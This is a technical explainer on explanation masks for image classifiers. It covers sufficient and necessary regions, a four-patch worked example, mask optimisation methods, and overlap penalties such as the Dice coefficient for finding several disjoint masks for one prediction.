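# Finding several non-overlapping explanation masks for one image prediction

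## What an explanation mask is and why one prediction can have several

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers who study explanations mostly use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories such as "Egyptian cat" or "ladybug". The classifier computes one number per category for each image, and a final step called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The category with the highest value is the classifier's decision, and that value is its score, or confidence. The output doesn't show which part of the picture the decision is based on.

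An explanation mask locates evidence for a classifier's decision by marking part of the image to keep and part to hide. Anyone can check a mask by covering the hidden part and running the classifier again to see whether the decision stays the same. Often several quite different masks pass this check for the same image. A photograph of a cat may still be classified as "cat" when only an ear is visible, and again when only a striped flank is visible. A small literature deals with finding such masks one after another without overlapping the earlier ones. Nearly all of its measurements come from VGG and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks of the mid-2010s, and from other networks of that period or soon after, including early vision transformers. The definitions apply to any classifier, but the number of masks found per image may not carry over to newer ones.

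### Masks and fills

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat a mask as a map that gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 hides it, and anything between does some of each. The network still needs a complete image, so something has to stand where the hidden pixels were. That replacement is the fill, which many papers call the baseline. Write x for the image, m for the mask and r for the fill. At each pixel u the masked image is then

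x̂(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · r(u)

If a pixel has brightness 200 and the fill has brightness 120, the pixel stays at 200 when m = 1, becomes 120 when m = 0, and becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140 when m = 0.25.

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, use this formula with a blurred copy of the image or plain black as the fill. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, fill with the average of the training images. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur; in their blur version, the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel instead of mixing in a second picture. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, combine a blurred copy with a heavily distorted copy of the same image, because blur alone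 leaves colours and faint textures that a network can use. The choice of fill is a problem in itself because it can change how a mask is judged.

### Sufficient, minimal and necessary regions

A region is *sufficient* if the classifier still reaches the original decision, at a stated threshold, when given only that region with fill everywhere else. The threshold differs between papers. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, fix a score in advance and require the masked image to reach it. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, require at least 90% of the full image's score. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, by default require only that the top category stay the same, whatever its score.

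That default is lenient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a washbasin that ResNet-50 identifies with confidence 0.6. A tiny region of the image is sufficient to keep "washbasin" as the top category, but with a confidence of 0.04. The threshold also affects how common multiple explanations appear to be. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for non-overlapping sufficient regions in ResNet-50. They found more than one in about 92% of the images when a region only had to keep the top category, and in about 48% when it also had to reach 90% of the original confidence.

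Formal work on explanation often uses "sufficient" more strictly. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) defines a part as sufficient only if every input that contains it gets the same label. If a rule returns "yes" whenever A or B holds, then A alone is sufficient, because no value of B can change the result. A patch of peacock feathers would be sufficient only if the model labeled the image "peacock" whatever surrounded the patch, even a bus. Mask methods for images test a practical version, in which one removes the rest of the input. Weinbauer and colleagues call this deletion sufficiency and point out that it is strictly weaker.

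A sufficient region is *minimal* if removing any part of it makes it insufficient. A minimal region isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient one. An image can have one minimal region of two patches and another of five, as long as the second region needs all five. Some methods do look for the smallest region. For example, the "extremal" mask in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) covers the least area that still brings the score up to the threshold.

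A region is *necessary* if removing it from the full image changes the decision. A preservation test checks sufficiency by keeping only the region and filling in the rest of the image. A deletion test checks necessity by filling in only the region. Fong and Vedaldi call the search for the smallest region to keep a "preservation game" and the search for the smallest region to remove a "deletion game".

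The two searches can find different regions. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) illustrates this with a photograph of a seal. The smallest sufficient region contains bits of the face with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the animal from it, but the classifier is over 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal prevents the classifier from confidently predicting "seal" is considerably larger.

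### A classifier with four patches

A toy case makes it possible to check everything by hand. Divide an image into four patches, a, b, c and d. The classifier gives the class a score of 0.95 if b and c are both visible. Otherwise it gives 0.91 if a and b are both visible, or c and d. In every other case the score is 0.3. The threshold is 0.9. There are sixteen ways to show or hide four patches:

| Visible patches | Score | Sufficient? |
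|---|---|---|
| none, or any single patch | 0.3 | no |
| a+c, a+d, b+d | 0.3 | no |
| a+b, c+d | 0.91 | yes |
| b+c | 0.95 | yes |
| a+b+d, a+c+d | 0.91 | yes |
| a+b+c, b+c+d, all four | 0.95 | yes |

Eight combinations are sufficient, but only three are minimal: {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The other five each contain at least one of these pairs, so they remain sufficient after at least one patch is removed.

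No single patch is necessary. Hiding a or d alone leaves the score at 0.95, and hiding b or c alone lowers it to 0.91, still above the threshold. Changing the decision requires hiding at least two patches, and only some pairs work. Hiding {b, c}, {a, c} or {b, d} lowers the score to 0.3, because each of these pairs includes at least one patch from each of the three minimal regions. The pair {b, c} is the only one that is both sufficient and necessary. Kelly and Chockler call such a region a complete explanation if no smaller part of it is both sufficient and necessary.

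Of the three minimal regions, only {a, b} and {c, d} are disjoint, meaning that they share no pixels. The highest-scoring pair, {b, c}, overlaps both, so a set of disjoint regions can contain either {b, c} alone or the other two.

The gap between the number of minimal regions and the number of disjoint ones can be much larger than this. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening imagine a classifier that accepts any image in which at least half the pixels (rounded down) are green, and an image that is entirely green. Every choice of half the pixels is then a minimal sufficient region. A 7 × 7 grid of patches has about 63 trillion such regions, but at most two of them can be disjoint.

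The toy example is similar to how ReX, an explanation tool, works. As *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes, ReX starts by cutting the image into four parts and running the classifier on combinations of them. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the procedure from many random starting cuts.

### Two disjoint regions, neither of them necessary

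The result for {a, b} and {c, d} holds more generally. Suppose an image has two disjoint sufficient regions, S and T, and that once the score reaches the threshold, adding pixels of the original image never lowers it below the threshold. Removing S from the full image leaves all of T, since the two share no pixels. T alone reaches the threshold, and the other remaining pixels cannot lower the score below it. The decision therefore stays the same, so S is not necessary. By the same argument, T is not necessary either.

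Kelly and Chockler prove the equivalent statement that, for classifiers of this kind, which they call monotonic, every sufficient region shares at least one pixel with every necessary region. This probably also explains some of the seal result. If an image contains five disjoint sufficient regions, a deletion mask has to remove part of all five, while a preservation mask has to keep only one.

The assumption about adding pixels holds for the toy example but not for real image classifiers. Some current methods still assume it, including *MiSS* (2026), which looks for minimal sufficient parts of three-dimensional point clouds. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug" and a small region that is sufficient for that label. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to that region changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

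So two disjoint sufficient regions in a real network do not prove that either is dispensable. But the argument needs the assumption only for the image with S removed, so running the classifier once on that image shows whether S is dispensable. Alternatively, one can require that a sufficient region preserve the decision under every partial uncovering of the rest of the image. Kelly and Chockler show that any region meeting this stronger condition overlaps every necessary region, whether or not the classifier is monotonic. A real photograph has too many partial uncoverings to test them all, so in practice one can only approximate the stronger condition.

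### What a single heat map or deletion score leaves out

The most familiar visual explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which gives each pixel one number for its importance. We can make one for the toy by hiding each patch in turn and measuring how far the score falls. The drops are 0 for a, 0.04 for b, 0.04 for c and 0 for d. On this map a and d look irrelevant and b and c look barely relevant, although a is half of one sufficient region and d is half of another. Trędowicz and colleagues note that sensitivity and sufficiency differ in general, since an image may hold the same information in more than one place.

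A single map remains inadequate even with a more sophisticated measure. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, rank pixels by "responsibility", which equals 1/(k + 1). Here k is the smallest number of other pixels one must hide, without changing the decision, so that also hiding this pixel changes it. Applied to patches, the measure gives all four a value of 1/2, so a and d now have nonzero values. But a classifier that needs any three of the four patches would produce the same flat map, even though it has no two disjoint sufficient regions. One number per patch cannot express "a with b, or c with d". Shitole and colleagues make the same criticism of saliency maps, using a goldfinch as their example.

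Deletion scores have a related defect. To compute one, a researcher removes pixels in a heat map's order of importance and records how quickly the class score falls. By convention, a fast fall means a good map. In the toy example, removing b and c lowers the score to 0.3, so a map that ranks them highest does well. Removing a and b only lowers the score to 0.91, so a map that ranks those two highest does badly, even though {a, b} is as sufficient as {b, c} at the stated threshold.

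One starfish image in the 2025 work on responsibility has a deletion score of 0.32, which looks poor, but an excellent 0.97 on the reverse test of adding pixels back. Its map has four separate peaks, each corresponding to an independent explanation. A high deletion score is to be expected when an image contains several explanations.

### Why photographs contain several, and what the classifier uses

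One prediction can have several masks partly because an object can have several features that identify it. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) builds a theory on the observation that a network can recognise a car by its headlights, its wheels or its windows. A car seen from the front may show no wheels, so a network that has learned several cues has an advantage. Byra and Skibbe add that there can also be several masks when an image contains more than one object or when something partly hides the object. They also found that their method, when started from different random values, sometimes produced non-overlapping masks for the same image, each of them plausible.

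In an example from Kawano and colleagues, ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, labels a photograph "Egyptian cat". Their search finds six non-overlapping regions, and the model gives the same label when shown any one of them alone. One region shows the right eye and stripes on the face, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. When all six are hidden, the label changes to "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly.

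The preservation test shows what evidence the classifier could use if it had nothing else. It does not show what the classifier used with the whole image in view, so it does not establish that the network used six pieces of evidence to recognise the cat. In the toy example, {a, b} alone is enough for the decision. But when all four patches are visible, the score of 0.95 comes from b and c, and hiding patch a does not change it. The classifier relies on the pair {a, b} only when c is missing.

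Deletion tests come closer to showing what the model used, since they leave most of the original image in place. Carter and colleagues note the drawback that a region found by deletion depends heavily on what surrounds it, whereas each of their sufficient regions is enough for the decision on its own. A successful deletion also doesn't show that every part of the region contributed. In the toy example, hiding {a, c} overturns the decision even though a contributed nothing to the original score.

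Anyone who looks for further masks therefore has to decide how to find the next one, how to keep it separate from those already found, and, hardest of all, whether to trust it. In a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "racket", Chockler and colleagues found two sufficient regions that contain part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. They found another on the tennis player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. The network may have learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, or the outline of the patch against the fill may happen to raise the score. The preservation test can't distinguish between these explanations.

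## Finding a single mask by optimisation

Trying every mask is infeasible, even on a coarse grid. A 28 × 28 grid whose cells are either visible or hidden has 2^784 possible masks, a number with 237 digits. Most methods instead start from one mask and improve it in small steps, keeping the classifier fixed. They let mask values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the class score changes smoothly as the values change. A backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise or fall as each mask value increases. The program moves every value slightly in the better direction, runs the classifier on the new masked image, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

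A method that optimises a mask for the score needs to keep the mask small, because keeping the whole image usually gives a high score and explains nothing. It also needs to stop the mask from breaking up into specks.

### A weighted sum of score, area and roughness

Fong and Vedaldi put all three aims into one number. For the search that keeps a region, the program looks for the mask m that maximises

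f(m) − λ · A(m) − β · S(m)

Here f(m) is the class score of the masked image, A(m) is the sum of all mask values, and S(m) measures roughness by adding up how sharply the mask changes between neighbouring pixels. Roughness is higher for scattered specks than for a compact patch, which has a shorter boundary.

Without some control on shape, the search finds patterns that confuse the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a deletion mask that should have hidden a pole instead put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. Besides penalising roughness, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarge it eightfold, which rules out fine patterns. They also randomly shift the image and mask relative to each other by a few pixels at each step, so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment. A run on GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, takes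 300 steps.

The method's weak point is that its result depends on the weights λ and β. For example, one mask might cover 5% of the image and score 0.70, while another covers 20% and scores 0.90. If we ignore roughness and measure area as a fraction of the image, the totals with λ = 1 are 0.65 and 0.70, so the optimisation selects the larger mask. With λ = 2 they are 0.60 and 0.50, so it selects the smaller one. The classifier gives no basis for choosing λ, because score, area and roughness have no common unit. Fong and Vedaldi used an area weight ten times larger when they tested how well their masks locate objects.

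### Fixing the area and sorting the mask values

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, the same two researchers and Mandela Patrick take area out of the trade-off. They fix the fraction a of the image that the mask may keep, and look for the mask of that area with the highest score:

m_a = the mask that maximises f(m), among smooth masks of area a

A gradient search needs a way to enforce the area. Counting the pixels with values near 1 doesn't work well, because somebody has to decide how near is near enough. Their solution is to sort all the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with the list that a perfect mask would give. For N pixels the perfect list, r_a, has (1 − a)N zeros followed by aN ones. The area term is the squared distance between the two lists:

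R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

Take ten pixels and a = 0.3, so that the perfect list is seven zeros and three ones. Suppose the current mask is

0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Perfect list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
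| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The area term is 0.36. It pushes the pixel at 0.6 towards 1 and the pixel at 0.3 towards 0. A mask with the value 0.3 everywhere has the same total, 3.0, but its area term is 2.10, so the term also pushes values towards 0 or 1. Any mask with exactly three ones and seven zeros has an area term of 0, so the position of the ones depends on the class score and the smoothness rule.

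The program then maximises f(m) − λR_a(m). Unlike the earlier weight, λ is used to make the mask meet the required area almost exactly. The researchers therefore make it as large as is computationally practical, starting at 300 and doubling it twice over 1,600 steps. Beyond a certain size, the value of λ hardly affects the resulting mask.

### Smooth masks that still reach 1

Ordinary blurring would make a mask smooth but also lower its peaks. For example, suppose a row of pixels has a single 1 among zeros, and the smoothing kernel has weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Ordinary convolution, which divides by the sum of the weights, turns the 1 into 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. No pixel is then fully visible, so the area term can't reach zero.

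The 2019 method uses max-convolution instead, which takes the largest weighted value in the neighbourhood rather than the average:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the coarse mask that the program adjusts, k is the kernel and m is the mask applied to the image. The single 1 now becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5. If the kernel equals 1 at its centre, every 1 in m̄ stays 1 in m, and m can't change more steeply than the kernel does. A plain maximum passes gradient information to only one value per neighbourhood, so the researchers instead use a softened version that lies between the maximum and the average. *SSplain* (2025), a later method made for photographs of the retina, has a hard limit on how much the mask keeps but goes back to a weighted penalty for smoothness.

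### The smallest area that is enough

One mask per area still leaves the question of which area to report. The 2019 answer is the smallest one that reaches a threshold f₀:

a* = the smallest a for which f(m_a) ≥ f₀

The researchers set f₀ to the full image's pre-softmax score. In most of their examples, the chosen masks fit closely around the object. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the full image.

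The program tried six areas on VGG16 (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%), so an answer of 20% means that the search failed at 10% and succeeded at 20%. A mask of 13% might have been enough, and a better search might have succeeded at 10%. The computation therefore doesn't establish the researchers' claim that no smaller mask reaches the threshold. The procedure also doesn't check that the region is minimal in the sense defined earlier.

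For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. Each area has its own best mask, which need not contain the smaller ones, so this does not show that adding pixels to a given region can't hurt. The ladybug that turned into an eft shows that it can. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because some images pass automatically. With those six areas, an image whose a* is 5% or 10% does not have two smaller areas to compare.

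### One coordinate network for all areas

The 2019 method optimises the mask for each area from scratch, so the 5% mask may lie on an animal's head and the 10% mask on its legs. Byra and Skibbe replace the grid of mask values with a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and the desired area, and outputs the mask value at that pixel. Running it for every pixel gives the whole mask. Networks that represent an image or a shape as a function of coordinates in this way are called implicit neural representations.

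The same weights produce the masks for all requested areas, and the output is a continuous function of the inputs. The mask therefore changes gradually as the requested area increases from 10% to 11%. This doesn't guarantee that the smaller mask lies inside the larger one, but in Byra and Skibbe's examples the masks mostly grow outwards from one place.

The network has five hidden layers of 256 units. Before the first layer, a fixed step converts the inputs into sines and cosines of several frequencies, because without it this type of network learns fine detail slowly. A smoothing filter like the one from 2019 follows the last layer. Training minimises −f(M) + λR_a(M), where f is now the probability after softmax and R_a is the mean of the squared differences instead of their sum. Each of the 4,000 training steps uses all pixel positions and one randomly drawn area between 2.5% and 20%. After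 training, the program computes the masks for areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% and keeps the smallest one that passes the threshold.

Byra and Skibbe set λ to 1, which makes the area a soft target again. A mask of zeros and ones that covers 15% of the image instead of the requested 10% has an area term of 0.05, so a gain of more than 0.05 in class probability outweighs it. They still found that the actual area followed the requested area more consistently than with the 2019 method. They acknowledge that the parts of the loss need balancing and that training can fail to converge.

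Each image needs its own network, which takes about three minutes to train on an Nvidia 4090 graphics card. Because the result depends on the random starting weights, Byra and Skibbe trained five networks per image and averaged their scores. For 752 images, that comes to roughly 190 hours of computing.

### What the precision score measures

Byra and Skibbe compared methods by precision, the share of the mask that lies inside the labelled object. If M is the set of pixels in the mask and S the set of pixels in the object, precision is |M ∩ S| / |M|. A mask of 1,000 pixels with 680 on the object has a precision of 0.68. They also reported a hit rate, the share of masks with a precision above 0.5.

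The experiments used ResNet-50 classifiers and two sets of photographs. ImageNet-S50 has 752 images from 50 categories, with a detailed outline of each object. The second set was 2,230 difficult images from PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 categories, with rectangular boxes treated as the objects. The comparison included two heat-map methods, RISE and Grad-CAM, whose heat maps were cut off at a fixed value to make masks. RISE averages the scores of many random masks, and Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of a late network layer.

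| Method | ImageNet-S50: precision (hit rate) | PASCAL VOC: precision (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.36 (0.28) | 0.39 (0.37) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.38 (0.37) |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.63 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.47) |
| Coordinate network | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.44 (0.44) |

The coordinate network performs best on ImageNet-S50, but the difference from extremal perturbations on PASCAL VOC is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that masks for neighbouring areas fit together.

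Precision ignores how much of the object the mask covers, so a single pixel on the object scores a perfect 1. More seriously, it compares the mask with an outline drawn by a person, not with the classifier's behaviour. Fong and Vedaldi's mask for a "chocolate sauce" photograph fell on a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they hid each object in turn, hiding the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more. That mask would have low precision against an outline of the jar, even though it correctly marked the object that mattered more to the classifier.

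In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show that heat maps for brain scans can overlap more with the tumour without becoming consistently more faithful to the model. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, with and without an extra training term meant to keep its Grad-CAM heat maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra term raised the share of the heat map inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. For a mask of only zeros and ones, this share is the same as precision. Faithfulness tests, which change the image, showed no consistent improvement. The score for restoring important pixels improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third test stayed at 0.57.

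### Mask searches from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly change what the program can adjust. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reduces the mask to a single rounded outline around a movable centre. Thirteen numbers describe the outline, so the search has little room for speckled patterns that exploit the network. On 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, 78% of the contour's weight fell inside the labelled object, compared with 81% for the 2019 masks. With DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, the contour scored 81% and the 2019 masks 76%. The error ranges overlap in both cases. The contour took 8.6 seconds per image and the 2019 method 6.1, both far less than the coordinate network. If the classifier needs both an ear and a distant paw, a single outline has to include the area between them, so hiding that area requires several outlines.

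Trędowicz and colleagues also optimise the mask's area. Their method rescales the mask values to a given average, the budget, and caps them at 1, so raising one pixel lowers the others. The loss is the squared change in the classifier's output plus twice the budget. This brings back a trade-off like that of 2017, but with the same weight for every classifier they tried. Lowering the budget by one percentage point offsets a drop of about 0.14 in class probability.

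On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they kept each method's top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from the surroundings. The average class probability was 74% for their masks and 24% for extremal perturbations. Part of this gap may come from the test, which needs a ranking of pixels, and a nearly black-and-white mask ranks few of them. They give the same explanation for why their method scored higher after 50 steps than after 500 (80% against 73%). The 50-step run takes about five seconds per image.

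Their program also draws new fills at every step, so a mask is less likely to succeed only because of one particular fill. *EXP-CAM* (2025) similarly adds a penalty when random noise outside the mask changes the label.

Some classifiers give no access to gradients, but a mask can still be found by sampling. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the image into 64 regions and search for the best set of exactly k regions. Their program samples many such sets, keeps the highest-scoring ones, makes the regions in them more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats. Adding one region at a time can miss good combinations. In the four-patch example, each patch scores 0.3 on its own, so the scores give no basis for the first choice, whereas sampling pairs would soon find {b, c}.

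None of these changes makes the program search for a second explanation. When a photograph shows a basket of strawberries, Trędowicz and colleagues' mask tends to settle on one berry or a few, because those are enough to preserve the output and each additional berry increases the area penalty. Restarting doesn't reliably help either. Across five random starts on the same classifier, the overlap between two masks averaged about 60% of their combined area. To find different evidence, the search needs a term that penalises reusing the first region.

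## Finding the next mask with a penalty on overlap

Byra and Skibbe add an overlap penalty to the loss of their coordinate network. They run an ordinary search for the first mask, then repeat the search as many times as the user asks. In each repetition, the loss penalises the new mask for covering pixels that earlier masks cover. The image and the classifier stay the same throughout.

### The algorithm

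Call the first mask M⁰. To find mask number n, the program takes three steps:

1. It adds up all earlier masks pixel by pixel and lowers any total above 1 to 1. The result, B, marks everything found so far.
2. It trains a new coordinate network, from fresh random weights, on the single-mask loss plus an overlap penalty.
3. It uses the trained network to produce the mask Mⁿ, stores it and returns to step 1.

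In symbols, the combined mask and the loss are

B(u) = min(1, M⁰(u) + M¹(u) + … + Mⁿ⁻¹(u))

loss(M) = −f(M) + λ_r · R_a(M) + λ_d · D(M, B)

The published algorithm sums the masks up to Mⁿ, but it only computes Mⁿ three lines later, so the sum has to stop at Mⁿ⁻¹. The clipping matters where soft edges meet. If two earlier masks have the values 0.7 and 0.6 at the same pixel, the sum is 1.3, which is more than full coverage.

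The first two terms of the loss are the class probability and the area term from the single-mask search. D is a soft Dice coefficient, a version of the Dice coefficient that accepts values between 0 and 1. For this term Byra and Skibbe cite *V-Net* (2016), which describes a network that outlines organs in three-dimensional medical scans. Its formula is

D(M, B) = 2 Σ M(u)B(u) / (Σ M(u)² + Σ B(u)²)

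with the sums running over all pixels. *V-Net* maximises D so that the predicted outline matches the correct one. Byra and Skibbe minimise it to keep the masks apart. The squares make D equal 1 for any two identical masks, even faint ones. Two masks with the value 0.5 on the same pixels have D = 1, whereas without the squares they would have D = 0.5. For masks of only zeros and ones the squares make no difference.

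Byra and Skibbe set both weights, λ_r and λ_d, to 1.

### Why the penalty doesn't change a mask's score

In a preservation test, the classifier's input contains only the candidate region, with fill everywhere else. The earlier regions are therefore hidden except where the candidate overlaps them. The penalty affects which mask the search selects, but not the class score of any particular mask.

In the four-patch example at the start of this report, the pair {c, d} scores 0.91 whether or not the search has already found {a, b}. So a later mask that passes the preservation test is as sufficient as it would have been if it had been found first.

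A deletion test, by contrast, hides only the candidate, so everything else stays visible, including the earlier regions. Hiding {c, d} leaves a and b in view, so the score remains 0.91 and {c, d} fails the test. A deletion search with an overlap penalty can still find disjoint regions. For example, hiding {a, c} lowers the score to 0.3, and so does hiding {b, d}. But these pairs aren't alternative explanations in the same sense, because each is necessary but not sufficient.

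*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* also describes a hybrid objective, which subtracts the score of the image without the region from the score of the region alone. For {b, c} that gives 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. For {a, b} it gives 0.91 − 0.91 = 0, because removing {a, b} leaves {c, d}, which also scores 0.91. {c, d} gets 0 for the same reason. The hybrid is a poor objective for finding alternatives, since each of two disjoint sufficient regions lowers the other's result. Byra and Skibbe use the preservation objective alone, which avoids this problem.

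### The penalty weakens from round to round

D compares the new mask with all earlier masks combined, so its denominator grows as masks accumulate. The following figures come from applying the formula to idealised masks, not from measurements by Byra and Skibbe.

Suppose every mask covers 5% of the image, consists of zeros and ones, and is disjoint from the others. After k masks, B covers 5k% of the image. A candidate that lies wholly inside B then has

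D = 2 × 5 / (5 + 5k) = 2 / (k + 1)

Now compare two candidates. One repeats an earlier region and scores 0.95, and the other is a fresh region that scores 0.50. Both have the requested area, so only the score and the penalty differ. With λ_d = 1 the totals are:

| Earlier masks | Penalty for repeating | Repeated region: score minus penalty | Fresh region: score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
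| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With four earlier masks, the repeated region now has a better total loss than the fresh region. A gradient search might still end at the fresh region, since it doesn't always find the best mask.

Additional rounds weaken the penalty only because they increase the covered area. One earlier mask of 20% weakens it as much as four masks of 5%, so a 5% candidate inside that mask also gets a penalty of only 0.40. If the first mask had to be large, the problem can appear in the second round. The penalty is also weak for large candidates. A 20% mask that contains all of a 5% first mask gets a penalty of only 2 × 5 / 25 = 0.40.

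### Other ways to measure overlap

The simplest fix is to penalise |M ∩ B| / |M|, the share of the new mask M that lies inside B, the area earlier masks already cover. A candidate entirely inside B then gets a penalty of 1 in every round, however large B has become.

This share and the Dice coefficient belong to one family. *Tversky loss function for image segmentation using 3D fully convolutional deep networks* (2017) uses an index with separate weights for the two kinds of mismatch. Applied to masks, it is

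T = |M ∩ B| / (|M ∩ B| + α · |M outside B| + β · |B outside M|)

This equals the Dice coefficient when α = β = 0.5, and the share of the new mask that overlaps B when α = 1 and β = 0. The Dice penalty weakens because it puts half of its mismatch weight on the parts of B outside the new mask, which don't affect whether the new mask covers a new region.

Another option is to compute the Dice coefficient between the new mask and each earlier mask, then add the coefficients. If all masks have the same area and the earlier ones are disjoint, this sum equals the share of the new mask that overlaps the earlier ones.

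Both repairs need a strict area term, because otherwise the search could lower the penalty by padding a repeated region. Suppose the requested area is 5%, and a mask of that size inside B grows to 10% by adding pixels outside B. Its overlapping share falls from 1 to 0.5, while the area term, with Byra and Skibbe's weight of 1, rises by only 0.05.

Recent work outside the search for explanation masks offers other formulas:

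- *CARE* (2026) trains a classifier for fine-grained categories and penalises the average cosine similarity between pairs of its attention maps, which show how strongly parts of the network weight each image patch.
- *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026) deals with image generation. It keeps the objects named in a prompt apart by penalising the shared area of two maps divided by their combined area, averaged over all pairs.
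- *LPD* (2025) trains a model to outline tissue types in microscope images. Its penalty on a pair of activation maps shrinks exponentially as the maps diverge.
- *DINO-QPM* (2026) takes the highest value at each pixel across all feature maps and rewards a large total. A map that covers only what others already cover adds nothing.

*CARE*, *LPD* and *DINO-QPM* apply their terms during training, so they change the model instead of finding masks that explain a finished classifier.

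Averaging overlap over all pairs of masks would also work badly for a search that adds one mask at a time. If a new mask copies one of k disjoint earlier masks, only one of the k(k + 1)/2 pairs overlaps. The penalty for copying is then 1.00, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.10 after one to four masks, so it shrinks faster than the Dice term. This matters less in *CARE* and *Rectify Then Diffuse*, which adjust all the maps together. The *DINO-QPM* reward would avoid the problem, because a mask that overlaps no earlier mask adds its full area to the total in any round, while a copy adds nothing.

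### A larger weight or a hard exclusion

Raising λ_d also counteracts the weakening. If the earlier masks are disjoint and all masks have equal area, setting λ_d to (k + 1)/2 keeps the penalty for a full repeat at 1. This gives weights of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for the second to fifth masks. Because a class probability can't exceed 1, a full repeat could then never score better than a fresh mask of the same area.

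Partial overlap would still be possible. A candidate with a fifth of its area inside B would add a penalty of 0.20 to the loss, so including the overlapping area would lower the total loss whenever it raised the score by more than 0.20.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) use a related procedure. They train one classifier, find the inputs it is most sensitive to, and train the next with a penalty on sensitivity to those inputs. In their toy experiment, they had to raise the penalty weight from 1,000 for the second classifier to 1,000,000 for the third.

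A hard exclusion forbids the covered pixels altogether, for example by multiplying every new mask by 1 − B. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) apply this idea to counterfactual images, which are versions of a photograph altered so that the classifier labels them differently. They add up how much earlier counterfactuals changed each pixel, and the next search cannot change pixels where the total is high.

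Blocking pixels forces the next explanation to a different place, but the classifier may respond to the same pattern there, as with masks on two neighbouring stretches of striped fur. Zeid and Bender's results are consistent with this. They made two counterfactuals per image and scored how much the changes differed in content, with higher scores meaning more diversity. On photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, their method scored 62.4, and three methods without an exclusion step scored between 39.9 and 51.7. On a version of the dataset they built so that blond hair appeared mostly on women, their method scored 35.8, the lowest of the five they compared. They attribute low diversity in such cases to the classifier's reliance on a few dominant features.

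In the four-patch example, a hard exclusion can also do worse than the soft penalty. The highest-scoring pair is {b, c}, so a good search finds it first. Excluding b and c then leaves only {a, d}, which scores 0.30 and is not sufficient. Under the Dice penalty with weight 1, {a, b} overlaps half of the first mask and has a higher total, 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, so the soft penalty selects this sufficient region instead. With a weight of 2, the total for {a, b} falls to −0.09 and the soft penalty also selects {a, d}.

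Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty for a different reason: the marked region may be imprecise. A mask's edge may be imprecise too. If the first mask covers a few pixels of a neighbouring feature, an exclusion prevents every later mask from including those pixels.

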